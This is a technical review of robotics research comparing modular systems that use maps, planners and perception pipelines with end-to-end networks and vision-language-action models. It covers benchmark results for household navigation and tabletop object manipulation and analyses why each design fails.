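| System | Simulation | Real homes | 95% interval for real homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% (48 of 60) | 68% to 88% |
| Modular with learned exploration | 81% | 90% (54 of 60) | 80% to 95% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% (14 of 60) | 14% to 35% |

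The modular system succeeded in every search where the end-to-end network did, and in 40 more where the network failed. This is much stronger evidence than robot experiments usually provide.

The evidence for learned exploration is weaker. The modular system succeeded in eight searches that the classical one failed, and the reverse happened in two. Equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. Only one of those eight failures was a failure to explore. The others came from bad depth readings or mislabelled objects, which the modular system may have avoided partly by taking a different route.

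Five of the modular system's six failures came from the depth sensor. When the robot approaches a doorway at an angle, noisy readings can make a wall appear across the doorway on the map, so the planner treats the room behind it as unreachable. Reflections in television screens also corrupted the map, and in one illustrated case a mirror added a second bed to the map. In the sixth failure, the robot ran out of steps before finding the toilet. The classical system's twelve failures divided evenly among depth noise, reflections, mislabelled objects and poor exploration.

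The end-to-end network exceeded the collision limit in 18 of its 46 failures. It also often detected the goal without stopping near it, or kept returning to the same rooms. In one search it saw the toilet but then headed back towards the living room.

### Was it the map or the training images?

The 77% and 23% figures come from two different networks. Gervet and colleagues first tested four versions of the end-to-end system in one home, running ten searches with each, then tested the best one in all six homes.

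| Version | Camera settings in training | Segmentation network trained on | Policy training | Simulation | One real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark's | Simulated images | Demonstrations, then trial and error | 77% | 0% |
| 2 | Robot's | Simulated images | Demonstrations, then trial and error | 71% | 0% |
| 3 | Robot's | Real photographs | Demonstrations, then trial and error | 61% | 10% |
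| 4 | Robot's | Real photographs | Demonstrations only | 48% | 30% |

The 77% comes from version 1 and the 23% from version 4. Version 4 alone fell from 48% to 23%, which is 25 points instead of 54. The modular system's 81% also depends on the counting method. The simulator scored 733 of 1,093 episodes as successes, or 67%. Gervet and colleagues got 81% by adding 157 episodes in which the robot had reached a suitable object that nobody had labelled as one. Neither point affects the gap of 67 percentage points in real homes.

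Gervet and colleagues attribute that gap mainly to the simulator's images, which don't look enough like real ones. When they tested segmentation alone, a network trained on simulated images saw its score on a standard accuracy measure fall from 0.45 to 0.10 on real images. A semantic map looks much the same whether a simulated or a real robot builds it, so an exploration network trained on simulated maps still works in a real home.

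The modular system therefore had two advantages. It had a map, and the only learned part that processed its camera images had been trained on real photographs. The classical system had no components trained in simulation. Version 4 also used a segmentation model trained on real photographs, but it still processed raw colour images with encoders trained in simulation.

Two experiments could have distinguished between these explanations. One would train the end-to-end network on real images, which Gervet and colleagues considered too expensive for mobile robots. The other would give the network only object labels, not colour images, which they name as future work. Version 1's simulated score suggests that such a network can explore a home without a map when the images are familiar. The experiment is good evidence that maps help a policy trained in simulation work in real homes, but much weaker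 evidence that a network trained on real images would need a map.

Who designed the systems also matters, because the last-named author, Devendra Singh Chaplot, had developed this kind of modular navigation in his doctoral work. That work, *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (Chaplot, 2021), used end-to-end learning for short-term navigation and modules with explicit maps for long-term tasks.

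### Harder tasks in simulation

*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) compares the best end-to-end and the best modular entry in that year's competitions. The comparison is entirely within simulation, so the difference between simulated and real images doesn't affect it.

| Task | Best end-to-end | Best modular |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 60% | 60% |
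| Find the source of a sound | 73% | 78% |
| Follow directions along a route | 14% | 46% |
| Carry out household instructions | 15% | 36% |
| Rearrange a room | 0.5% | 29% |

Modular systems have little or no advantage in the two simple searches and a large one in the longer tasks. Deitke and colleagues suggest that longer tasks make exploration exponentially harder for a network that learns by trial and error, whereas developers can train each module directly on its own job. This is the same argument as the one for intermediate supervision, and it doesn't depend on maps.

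These were competition entries, not a controlled experiment, so the teams differed in data, computing power and effort. The 14% for following directions is the organisers' baseline, which ranked tenth. The winning system in that contest, Reborn, proposes nearby waypoints, chooses one and drives to it, so it divides the task by time scale as well as by function. More data can also help a single network. According to Deitke and colleagues, a simple network trained on 10,000 computer-generated houses set records in object search and an easier version of the rearrangement task.

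### Navigating without a map

A robot sent to a point, such as five metres north and two metres west, doesn't need to recognise objects. This task tests the part of navigation where a map should matter most. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that navigates without a map. One network compares successive images to estimate how far the robot has moved, a process called visual odometry, and updates the direction and distance to the goal. A second network uses that direction and distance, along with the depth image, to choose a movement.

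The system reached 99.8% of goals in simulated homes when it was given the robot's true position, despite noisy cameras and motors. When it had to estimate the position itself, it initially reached 64%. A larger odometry network, ten times as much training data and other improvements raised this to 96%, while the network that chose the movements stayed the same. The system then won the 2021 Habitat Challenge, a simulated competition, with 94%.

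In nine trials on a real robot, the map-free agent succeeded once. On average it covered 92% of the distance, but it usually failed to stop within the required 36 cm of the goal. The simulated results show that a robot can navigate without a map if it knows where it is, but Partsey and colleagues say a map may still be the best way to keep track of position over long distances.

Their system is modular even though it has no map. The drone navigator in *Grounded Vision-Language Navigation for UAVs with Open-Vocabulary Goal Understanding* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is also modular without a map. A language model rewrites the instruction, a second model picks the best-matching photograph from a prepared set, and a third plans a path towards what the photograph shows. An experiment that removes the map therefore tests only one part of the case for modules.

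A network with no mapping module may also build something like a map internally. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained simulated robots that could sense only their own position and heading. The robots reached 95% of goals in unfamiliar houses, mostly by following walls, but almost none without memory. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps.

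The researchers then copied the memory of a robot that had finished a trip into a second robot, which made the same trip far better than it could without the copy and skipped many of the first robot's detours. They could also reconstruct a detailed map of the free floor space from the memory alone. Networks "without a map" are therefore better described as lacking a hand-designed map.

The detours were missing because the memory kept mainly what the robot needed to reach its current goal. That is efficient for one trip, but it could be a handicap if the next goal is something the robot passed on a detour.

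### Several goals in one house

Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues (2024), in *GOAT-Bench*, tested this with simulated episodes in which a robot has to find five to ten objects in the same house. Each goal comes as a category name, a description or a photograph. Besides success, they measured success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = average of S × l / max(p, l)

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest route and p the length of the route taken. A robot that walks 8 metres to a goal 6 metres away scores 0.75. These are the results for object categories that were absent from training, with SPL in per cent:

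| System | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, with a map | 24.9% | 17.2 |
| Three networks, one per type of goal | 29.5% | 11.3 |
| Single network | 12.3% | 6.8 |
| Modular, with perfect object labels | 54.3% | 41.0 |

The three specialised networks found more objects than the map-based system but took much longer routes. They kept no memory from one goal to the next. The single network carried its memory forward but did worst on both measures. Khanna and colleagues suspect that the single network's image and text features captured too little about specific objects, and that learning such long tasks by trial and error is hard.

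In another test, this time with familiar object categories, each system's memory was erased after every goal. The modular system's SPL fell from 17.6 to 9.4 and its success rate from 26% to 21%. The single network's SPL hardly changed, from 9.4 to 9.0. The network may have held a kind of map in its internal memory, but this helped it little on later goals.

The modular system was also the most sensitive to how a person specified the goal. Synonyms, paraphrases and noisy photographs cut its success rate by 53%, compared with 25% for the specialised networks. Its object detector often didn't recognise less common synonyms, and an object the detector misses isn't added to the map. Perfect labels more than doubled its success rate, so perception limited it more than mapping or planning did.

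A real-world version of the modular system did much better with a fixed list of 15 object categories. In *GOAT* (2023), it reached 83% of 675 goals across nine homes. Its success rate rose from 60% for the first goal to 90% after it had explored. This improvement is hard to explain without lasting memory, though that memory may not have to be a map.

Newer systems give the stored information to a VLM. The agent in *3D-Mem* (2024) keeps a memory of the scene and uses a VLM to decide where to go. Erasing this memory after each goal again mainly reduced efficiency. *HIMM* (2026) reports 68.9% success and an SPL of 48.9 for 3D-Mem running on GPT-4o, compared with 72.8% and 56.1 for its own memory system. The difference in success is only about 11 of 278 goals. Both success rates are far above the 2024 modular system's 25%, although they come from a tenth of the benchmark's episodes. The newer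 agents differ from that system in both the memory and the model that uses it, so the improvement can't be credited to the map alone.

### Navigators built on large models

Large models have also improved the mapless approach. Developers can fine-tune a VLM to output the next movement from a written route and the video recorded so far. NaVid introduced this approach, and Uni-NaVid, NaVILA and StreamVLN developed it further. Because the underlying models have already learned from huge numbers of real images, they should be less prone to the problem that made Habitat-Web fail.

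Wang and colleagues list success rates for following written directions through unfamiliar simulated buildings. Their own system, CLASH, has the highest.

| System | Approach | Camera view | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | Video history | One camera | 37% |
| Uni-NaVid | Video history | One camera | 47% |
| NaVILA | Video history | One camera | 54% |
| StreamVLN | Video history | One camera | 57% |
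| g3D-LF | Map-based | One camera | 49% |
| g3D-LF | Map-based | Panorama | 61% |
| ETPNav | Map of visited places | Panorama | 57% |
| CLASH | Map of visited places, plus a VLM | Panorama | 65% |

The two g3D-LF rows compare the same map-based design with different camera views. With a single forward view instead of a view in all directions, it scores 12 points lower and does worse than the two best video models. Much of the apparent advantage of map-based systems in this table may therefore come from the wider view. Training data also affects the scores. Without extra data from outside the navigation task, StreamVLN scores 53% and NaVILA 50%.

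CLASH combines a small planner, trained for this task, with a general VLM of 72 billion parameters. The small planner assigns a probability to each nearby waypoint. The system then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns these probabilities into a list of plausible choices. With the setting that Wang and colleagues prefer, the list contains every waypoint with a probability of at least 3%. If only one qualifies, the robot goes there. Otherwise the VLM chooses, and if it disagrees with the small planner the system mixes the two:

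p = (1 − α) × p(small) + α × p(large)

Here α is a tenth of the number of plausible waypoints, capped at 0.9. In one example there were two plausible waypoints, so α was 0.2. The small planner gave the wrong waypoint 0.56 and the right one 0.43. The wrong waypoint then scored 0.8 × 0.56 ≈ 0.45. The right one scored 0.8 × 0.43 ≈ 0.34 plus 0.2 times the VLM's confidence, so any confidence above 0.52 was enough to correct the mistake.

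Such corrections barely changed the success rate in simulation. The small planner succeeded in 64.5% of episodes alone and 64.6% with the VLM, while SPL fell from 57.9 to 55.2. When the robot followed the VLM's choice in every uncertain case, success fell to 62.6%. The VLM did help the robot stop closer to the goal. When success required stopping within one metre of the goal instead of three, the VLM raised the success rate by about 9% in relative terms.

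Another ablation tested whether the map of visited places that ETPNav uses to make decisions leaves out useful detail. Adding a second branch that compares the instruction with the current view in detail raised success from 60% to 64% with one set of starting weights, but lowered it from 57% to 56% with another. Wang and colleagues did not test CLASH without its map, so their results don't show how much the map contributes.

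CLASH has separate modules but used less computing time per episode than StreamVLN, averaging 32 seconds to StreamVLN's 42, although CLASH's VLM ran on four more powerful processors. It needs 3.6 seconds per decision, compared with 0.7 for StreamVLN, but each decision covers a longer stretch. According to *VLingNav* (2026), the video model NaVid takes much longer to respond as its video grows. Many video models also make the robot stop and wait for each answer. The method in *LiveVLN* (2026) cut this waiting time by more than 70% on real robots, with little change in benchmark scores.

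Wang and colleagues replaced two learned parts of CLASH with conventional ones for use in the real world. A clustering algorithm finds waypoints in laser scans, and a standard controller builds a map as it drives. They used a neural network for driving in simulation but didn't expect it to work well in the real world.

They then ran 40 episodes in university buildings without further training. CLASH succeeded in 55% of them with the 72-billion-parameter VLM and in 35% with a 7-billion-parameter one that they had fine-tuned on the navigation data. In simulation, the two versions had been within about a point of each other. With only 40 episodes, some of the difference may be due to chance, and the smaller model may reason less well about space. But Wang and colleagues also suspect that it had adapted too closely to its training data, much as Habitat-Web had. If so, a modular system with a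 map doesn't prevent this problem when the model inside it still works from camera images.

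## Does a perception-and-planning pipeline beat a single model at handling objects?

Handling objects requires a more exact map than navigation does, because a mobile robot can stop ten centimetres from its planned position and still find the sofa, while a gripper two centimetres off misses the carrot. A map also leaves out much of what matters once the gripper touches something, such as how easily a packet slips. The most detailed comparison of the two designs on this kind of work tested TiPToP, a pipeline by Shen and colleagues, against π0.5-DROID, a VLA.

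### Two trays, two packets and a soda can

In one of TiPToP's tasks, the instruction is "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". The table holds two trays, two packets of peanut butter crackers, and other snacks that look similar. A soda can right next to the left packet blocks every grasp on it.

FoundationStereo, the depth network, matches points between the wrist camera's two pictures. If a point is shifted by d pixels from one picture to the other, its distance is

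Z = fb / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and b is the spacing between the lenses. For example, if f is 700 and b is 6.3 cm, a shift of 63 pixels means that the packet is 70 cm away. An error of one pixel would change that by about 1 cm.

The software turns every pixel into a 3D point and converts the points to the robot's coordinates, using the arm's joint angles and the camera's position and angle on the wrist. Measuring the camera's position and angle is called calibration. If the measured angle is wrong by one degree, a packet 70 cm away appears 1.2 cm from where it is.

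A second network, M2T2, processes all the points together and proposes grasps, each with a gripper position, a gripper angle and a confidence score. Here it proposes grasps for the trays, the can and one packet, but none for the other packet. According to TiPToP's documentation, this can happen with small or partly hidden objects in clutter. The planner then uses a simple rule that samples grasps from above.

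Meanwhile, the VLM Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 receives the picture and the instruction in a single query. It returns a labelled box around each relevant object and a logical goal:

On(right crackers, right tray) ∧ On(left crackers, left tray)

To get this right, the VLM has to distinguish the peanut butter crackers from the other snacks and interpret "each tray" as one packet per tray.

The segmentation network SAM-2 then outlines the object in each box, which identifies the 3D points that belong to it. A single viewpoint reveals only part of a packet, so the software extends the visible points straight down to the height of the lowest one and wraps the result in a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. The software also assigns each proposed grasp to the nearest object.

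The planner, cuTAMP, lists possible sequences of actions. The shortest ones pick up each packet and place it on its tray. Each sequence leaves some details open, such as the exact grasp, the spot on the tray and the arm's joint angles. The planner fills these in with a large batch of random guesses, then adjusts all the guesses at once to remove collisions, unstable placements and positions the arm can't reach. No guess works for the short sequences because the can is in the way, but the planner finds a solution for a longer sequence that first moves the can elsewhere on the table. Nobody had to write a rule for this, because the need to move the can follows from the geometry.

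Finally, a motion planner computes collision-free paths, and a controller follows them open loop, to within about 5 mm.

### The results of 165 trials

Shen and colleagues ran both systems on 28 tabletop scenes, with five or ten trials per scene. Distractor scenes contain irrelevant objects, semantic scenes require some interpretation, as in "pick up the largest toy", and multi-step scenes require several moves.

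| Type of scene | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Distractor | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Semantic | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Multi-step | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All | 98 of 165 (59%) | 55 of 165 (33%) |

TiPToP did better in 21 scenes and worse in 6, with one tie. Equally good systems would produce a split this uneven only about once in 170 comparisons.

The VLA's lead on simple scenes is small enough to be chance, and it depends on one scene. In simulation, π0.5-DROID put a banana in a bin in nine of ten trials, while TiPToP never did. In the other four simple scenes, TiPToP succeeded 22 times and π0.5-DROID 18 times.

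Shen and colleagues also gave partial credit, which shows where some of the VLA's attempts went wrong. In one scene, the robot had to put a banana in the box that already held fruit. It earned half the credit for using any box and the rest for using the right one. π0.5-DROID never succeeded but averaged 30%, which implies that in three of its five trials it managed to put the banana in a box but chose the wrong one.

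TiPToP was usually faster too, even though it plans before it moves. In the simplest cracker scene, its successful trials averaged 14.9 seconds, including 7.0 for perception and planning, compared with 32.2 seconds for the VLA. According to TiPToP's project page, the VLA sometimes idled or reached the two-minute limit. TiPToP's time advantage shrank in scenes with more steps. In one where a can blocked the tray, both systems averaged 31.2 seconds.

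### Where the advantage came from

TiPToP's designers ran their eight scenes on a robot at MIT, and the outside team ran its 15 on another robot at the University of Pennsylvania. The other five scenes were simulated.

| Setting | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' robot | 28 of 40 (70%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Outside team's robot | 42 of 75 (56%) | 27 of 75 (36%) |
| Simulation | 28 of 50 (56%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |

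The gap is more than twice as large on the designers' robot as on the outside team's. This doesn't necessarily mean that the designers favoured their own system, because they also ran five of the seven multi-step scenes, where TiPToP should have the greatest advantage. But it does mean that the multi-step result has little independent support. The outside team ran only one multi-step scene, in which the robot had to put AirPods in a cup, and the VLA won it by three successes to one. (The outside evaluators are also co-authors of the paper, so they are independent of the system's development but not of its publication.)

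The semantic result is much better supported. The outside team ran all eight scenes whose instructions needed interpretation, and TiPToP beat the VLA in seven. In the team's other seven scenes, the systems were almost level, with 16 successes out of 35 for TiPToP and 17 out of 35 for the VLA, so TiPToP's whole advantage on that team's robot came from the semantic scenes.

That advantage may come more from the VLM than from the modular design. TiPToP passes the instruction to Gemini, a large general model that Google adapted for robotics. π0.5 has only 3.3 billion parameters, and its fine-tuning data consists of robot movements. A single model that understood language as well as Gemini does might also have put the banana in the right box. The pipeline clearly does offer a way to use such a model without retraining it to control an arm.

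Each system had a sensing advantage. TiPToP could calculate distances from its stereo pair, while the VLA had no depth measurements but received new images throughout the task. TiPToP needs every relevant object to be at least partly visible from its starting viewpoint, and the outside team placed the objects within that view.

The VLA had the advantage in training data, with 350 hours of demonstrations, although TiPToP's perception networks were also trained extensively. William Shen told MIT that the team was surprised that a system without robot training data could match models trained on hundreds of hours of it.

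The tasks favoured TiPToP because every scene involved picking things up and putting them down, which is almost all that TiPToP can do. Its designers added whiteboard wiping in less than a day by defining a new action and writing a controller for it. Folding a shirt would be much harder to add, because the planner assumes rigid objects. A VLA can in principle learn either skill from demonstrations.

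### Slipped grasps and bananas

In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues ran TiPToP alone on random arrangements of objects, from one object on an otherwise clear table to five among distractors. It succeeded 118 times. Because they had a record of each module's output, they could trace all 55 failures to a cause. Their project page gives a finer breakdown.

| Source of failure | Failures | What went wrong |
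|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 31 | 20 grasps from M2T2 and 11 from the fallback rule missed, slipped or were unstable |
| Scene reconstruction | 13 | Badly shaped meshes caused collisions or ruled out good grasps |
| VLM | 6 | Five missed objects and one wrong goal |
| Planner | 5 | Three searches found no path in time, and two objects moved in the gripper |

Only 11 trials (6%) failed because of errors in understanding the instruction or planning the moves. Most failures came from physical contact. If every failed grasp had held, the success rate would have risen from 68% to at most 86%.

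Slips are especially costly for TiPToP. Because it never looks again, a single missed grasp usually ruins the trial, whereas the VLA can try again. When the task was to put red cubes on a plate, it succeeded in all five trials and TiPToP in one. (The VLA's partial scores imply that it also put a distractor on the plate in two of those trials, which didn't count against its success rate.)

Bananas cause trouble because a convex hull fills in their inner curve. If a banana is 3.5 cm thick and its middle curves 4 cm away from a line between its tips, the hull is 7.5 cm thick at the middle. To grip the banana there, one finger has to enter space that is solid in the mesh, so the collision check rejects the grasp.

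Grasping wasn't the main problem in the simulated banana task, though. TiPToP's partial score of 70% implies that it carried the banana to the bin in at least eight of its ten trials but failed to place it. The hull may have caused these failures too, since a wrongly shaped mesh also makes the planner mispredict how an object will rest. The bin's hull would be a solid block with no opening. TiPToP's documentation describes a related problem with round plates. The planner represents the plate's surface as a rectangular box whose corners stick out past the plate, so it may choose a spot where the object overhangs the edge.

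Modular systems in general need not share this pipeline's weaknesses. TiPToP already has an optional network, RecGen, that reconstructs an object's full shape, though it takes about ten seconds per object on Shen and colleagues' hardware. Looking again after each step would let the robot retry a failed grasp, but it would add several seconds each time. The VLA needs no extra modules for either problem because it never builds a mesh and it adjusts as it goes.

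### Nine thousand simulated trials

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger set of simulated tests in household and other indoor scenes. TiPToP was tested on nine picking and placing tasks, with 1,000 episodes each. It was not tested on opening and closing drawers, cabinets and similar fixtures, because it doesn't support those tasks.

The table shows success rates in per cent on five of the nine tasks and overall. Cosmos3-Nano is a world action model, a network that predicts future video along with the robot's actions.

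| System | Pick | Pick, standard rendering | Pick, random cameras | Place next to | Place by colour | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiPToP | 68.7 | 50.0 | 47.8 | 38.0 | 31.5 | 46.1 |
| WALL-OSS-0.5 (VLA) | 73.8 | 47.9 | 30.1 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 41.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 65.5 | 32.3 | 25.7 | 22.9 | 34.3 | 37.8 |
| π0.5-DROID (VLA) | 36.4 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| Best MolmoBot (VLA) | 92.8 | 66.8 | 63.7 | 28.7 | 67.8 | 60.1 |

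Of the five systems, only MolmoBot was trained on data from the same family of simulators. With that data, the single model beat the pipeline, TiPToP, by 14 points overall. Among the four systems without it, TiPToP ranked first overall and on five of the nine tasks.

Shen and colleagues say that these five tasks involve complex instructions and constraints, but the scores only partly support that explanation. Three of the five are variants of picking up an object, with different rendering or camera positions. The colour task directly tests whether a robot follows the wording of an instruction, because it includes several similar containers in different colours. Cosmos3-Nano did slightly better than TiPToP on that task.

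TiPToP was also less affected by camera changes. With random cameras, it scored only 2 points lower than with standard rendering, while WALL-OSS-0.5 scored 18 points lower. TiPToP ignores external cameras and begins every episode by moving its wrist camera to a fixed pose. This probably also protects it from changes in the arm's starting position, which Kim and colleagues found could sharply reduce the success of some VLAs.

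Compared with the other systems, TiPToP did best at placing one object next to another, where it beat even MolmoBot. To succeed, the robot must leave a gap of less than 5 cm between the objects without pushing the second object more than 5 cm. A planner can treat these distances as explicit constraints, while a VLA has to learn from examples what "next to" means.

TiPToP also had an advantage it wouldn't have on a real table, because the simulator supplied the exact depth that its stereo network would otherwise have to estimate. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between scores in their simulator and real-world success, but they measured it for learned policies that work from camera images. It may not hold for a system that receives perfect depth only in simulation.

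The pipeline's lead over other systems without simulator training also shrank within months. When *Achieving SOTA on the MolmoSpaces benchmark with Inference-Time Search* (Kumar, 2026) reported the pipeline's 46.1% in May, that score was nearly double the next-best result. The revised paper puts WALL-OSS-0.5 within five points of the pipeline. Comparing the pipeline with π0.5 alone would now greatly overstate the gap between pipelines and single models.

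NVIDIA's leaderboard for RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, shows a similar pattern. In December 2026, two other pipelines that combine task and motion planning with pretrained models, Cosmic and Phoenix, scored 42.3% and 34.4%. Both beat π0.5 (28.0%) but scored below the newer VLA BiMind v0.5 (49.2%) and the world action model Praxis-1 (46.2%). Unlike these single models, the two pipelines received depth measurements.

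BiMind's advantage over Cosmic was greatest on relational tasks, which involve counting, spatial relations and instructions that name several objects. BiMind succeeded on 59% of them, compared with 39% for Cosmic. So not every pipeline does better on complicated instructions, as TiPToP did against π0.5. General-purpose models that control the robot themselves have since outperformed both designs on some tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 14.2 points above the best robot policy listed for RoboLab in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), and it succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, compared with 18 for π0.5, in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026).

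### When the planner can't see the table

TiPToP gives the instruction and the picture to the same model. Many earlier pipelines used a language model to interpret the instruction and a separate specialist detector to find the objects. *From Grounding to Manipulation* (Sui, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this two-model approach works, using 30 photographs of cluttered tables and 473 instructions.

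The first test measured whether each model could find a named object. GroundingDINO, a detector popular in robot pipelines, averaged 41% in its smaller version and 37% in its larger one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general multimodal model of the time, reached 82%. Some general models did no better than the detector, and the weakest scored 28%, so general training alone didn't guarantee better results.

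The detector often depended on visible features. It found a "blue ball" but missed the same object when the prompt was just "ball". It consistently labelled a screwdriver as a marker, and it missed almost all the plain metal cans.

For harder instructions, Sui and colleagues connected the detector to GPT-4. GPT-4 identified the object the person wanted, queried the detector for candidates, and chose among the returned boxes without receiving the image. The table gives the range of accuracy across easy, medium and hard scenes.

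| Type of instruction | Detector with GPT-4 | GPT-4V | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit ("I need a tool to tighten the screws") | 0–5% | 63–75% | 78–99% |
| By attribute ("the red-capped marker") | 32–52% | 42–75% | 78–89% |
| By position ("the cup in front of the screwdriver") | 13–19% | 46–66% | 82–86% |

GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, which makes it the closest to a controlled comparison. It had an advantage because it chose among objects already tagged with numbers, while the pipeline had to find them first. Even allowing for that, the pipeline did remarkably badly on implicit instructions. Picking at random from 20 objects would be right 5% of the time.

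Sui and colleagues attribute this to a lack of built-in reasoning about what objects are for. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 can easily infer from text alone that a screwdriver tightens screws. Weak detection can't fully explain it either, because the same detector found 35% to 52% of named objects.

A more likely cause is that information gets lost between the two models. The colour in an instruction such as "the red-capped marker" helps the detector, but an implicit instruction has no such clue. GPT-4 can't add the colour of the screwdriver's handle because it receives no image. It has to send a bare word like "screwdriver", the kind of prompt GroundingDINO handles worst. If the detector then labels the screwdriver as a marker, GPT-4 can't check the label against the image.

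A similar loss of information affects instructions about position. One test instruction refers to "the marker aligned with the ruler". A detector's box is an upright rectangle, so two markers lying along opposite diagonals can have identical boxes. The boxes therefore can't show which marker lines up with the ruler, however well the language model reasons about them.

This failure doesn't count against pipelines in general. TiPToP is also modular, but one model interprets the instruction and the image together, then passes specific objects and goals to modules that handle geometry. In the 173 traced trials, its VLM missed an object five times and produced one wrong goal. Those trials used different scenes from the photographs, so the error rates aren't directly comparable, but they show that the handover can work well when the model that interprets the instruction also receives the image.

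The experiments by Sui and colleagues also provide less evidence about single models than about pipelines. They tested VLAs separately, on movement tasks, and not on the cluttered photographs. Adding distractor objects to the movement tasks cut the success of one VLA, NORA, from 25 to 17 of 30 trials, which is consistent with π0.5-DROID's weak results in TiPToP's distractor scenes. The photographs don't test movement, and *AgenticLab* (2026), which ran VLM-based agents on real robots, reports that tests on still images often miss failures that appear in real-robot runs.

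Sui and colleagues tested only GroundingDINO, so it remains unclear whether newer specialist detectors have closed the gap with general models. Cosmic's results hint that small perception models can be good enough. NVIDIA's leaderboard lists Cosmic at about 350 million parameters, within the usual range for specialist models. On RoboLab's visual tasks, which depend on colour, size and object type, it succeeded in 39.8% of episodes, compared with 40.7% for the 8-billion-parameter BiMind v0.5. However, the leaderboard doesn't name Cosmic's components, and a robot can also fail these tasks by dropping an object that it identified correctly.

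## Does a separate planner help a robot policy on long or altered tasks?

Most of the manipulation tests so far required only a few movements. A policy that can make each movement may still fail a task that requires many of them in sequence. *LADDER* tests this with 145 simulated tasks of 1 to 10 subgoals, where each subgoal is to move one object to one place. Within a scene, a longer task keeps every subgoal of a shorter one and adds more. For example, "put the carrot on the ..." becomes "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate", and eventually an instruction with ten placements. The objects stay the same size, but longer tasks have more of them on the table and a larger plate or towel to hold them.

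Some tasks add a rule, such as leaving the eggplant alone, filling a bin in a stated order, or putting a carrot on a plate and then moving it to a towel. Each system attempted the same 2,024 episodes, 1,672 with a WidowX arm and 352 with a Franka arm.

### Four decisions above the same policy

The benchmark's developers placed several orchestrators above the same VLAs. They used π0.5-DROID on the Franka and, on the WidowX, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on about 44,000 demonstrations. Neither VLA was trained on the benchmark's tasks. The orchestrators differ in four decisions.

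- Planning. A VLM splits the instruction into single-object commands at the start of the episode.
- Trigger. Something has to decide when the VLA's attempt is over. One version uses a timer of 5.4 seconds on the WidowX and 16.7 on the Franka. Another waits for the gripper to close and then open again.
- Verification. A VLM receives the latest images and counts how many objects of the right kind are at the destination.
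- Recovery. If the count is too low, the orchestrator usually repeats the same command. Versions without a check always move on.

Another version receives the correct list of subgoals and reads the simulator's record of what the robot has completed. This perfect check isn't possible on a real robot, but this version shows how well the VLA could do if planning and checking never went wrong.

The table gives success rates in per cent, pooled over both arms. PSP-Agent and GPT-Policy have no VLA and call motion primitives instead.

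| Subgoals | Bare policy | Plan, timer | Plan, gripper signal | Plan, VLM check | Plan, perfect check | PSP-Agent | GPT-Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| 2 | 26.9 | 49.2 | 54.9 | 58.4 | 64.7 | 71.5 | 86.4 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 23.5 | 28.9 | 36.0 | 42.9 | 55.1 | 76.5 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 19.9 | 26.2 | 42.2 | 65.2 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 | 27.3 | 51.9 |
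| All, 1 to 10 | 11.0 | 18.4 | 21.7 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 40.1 | 62.0 |

A planner helps a lot on tasks with two or more subgoals, but not on tasks with only one, where there is nothing to split. Across all tasks, the plan with a timer adds about 7 points to the bare policy's success rate, the gripper signal adds another 3, and the VLM's check adds another 3. VoLo, an existing orchestrator that can also revise its plan, scored 25.3%, which is indistinguishable from the score of the version with the VLM check.

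The check didn't help everywhere. On the Franka arm, success was 28.1% without it and 25.6% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The unchecked version had an advantage on that arm because it restarted its plan after the last subgoal, so it could retry anything it had missed, even without a record of what that was.

### Multiplication against measurement

Each cell below gives the pⁿ prediction for independent steps, with the one-subgoal rate as p, followed by the measured rate, in per cent.

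| Subgoals | Bare policy | Plan, VLM check | Plan, perfect check | GPT-Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73 → 27 | 64 → 58 | 64 → 65 | 80 → 86 |
| 3 | 62 → 7 | 52 → 36 | 52 → 43 | 72 → 76 |
| 4 | 53 → 4 | 41 → 20 | 41 → 26 | 64 → 65 |
| 5 | 45 → 0 | 33 → 8 | 33 → 11 | 58 → 52 |

GPT-Policy stays within about six points of the prediction. This close match is partly luck, because p comes from only eight tasks and the mix of rules changes as tasks get longer. The systems built on a VLA fall well below the prediction, and the bare policy falls below it immediately.

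For the bare policy, the main reason is probably that p describes a different kind of instruction. Its training demonstrations mostly show one object going to one place, so an instruction that names several objects is unfamiliar. In the largest group of WidowX tasks, the bare policy placed one to two objects on average, whether the instruction required two placements or ten. On the Franka, π0.5 kept going for longer and completed 60% of the subgoals in the ten-subgoal tasks, but it finished the whole task in only 2 of 32 episodes.

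Results from the timer version support this explanation. It uses the same VLA and checks nothing, but sending one command at a time raised success on two-subgoal tasks from 27% to 49%. The effect is especially clear when the robot has to leave an object alone, as in "put everything except the eggplant on the plate". On such instructions, the bare policy succeeded in 1 of 168 episodes and the timer version in 31%. The planner turns "everything except" into a list of objects, so the VLA never has to interpret the exception.

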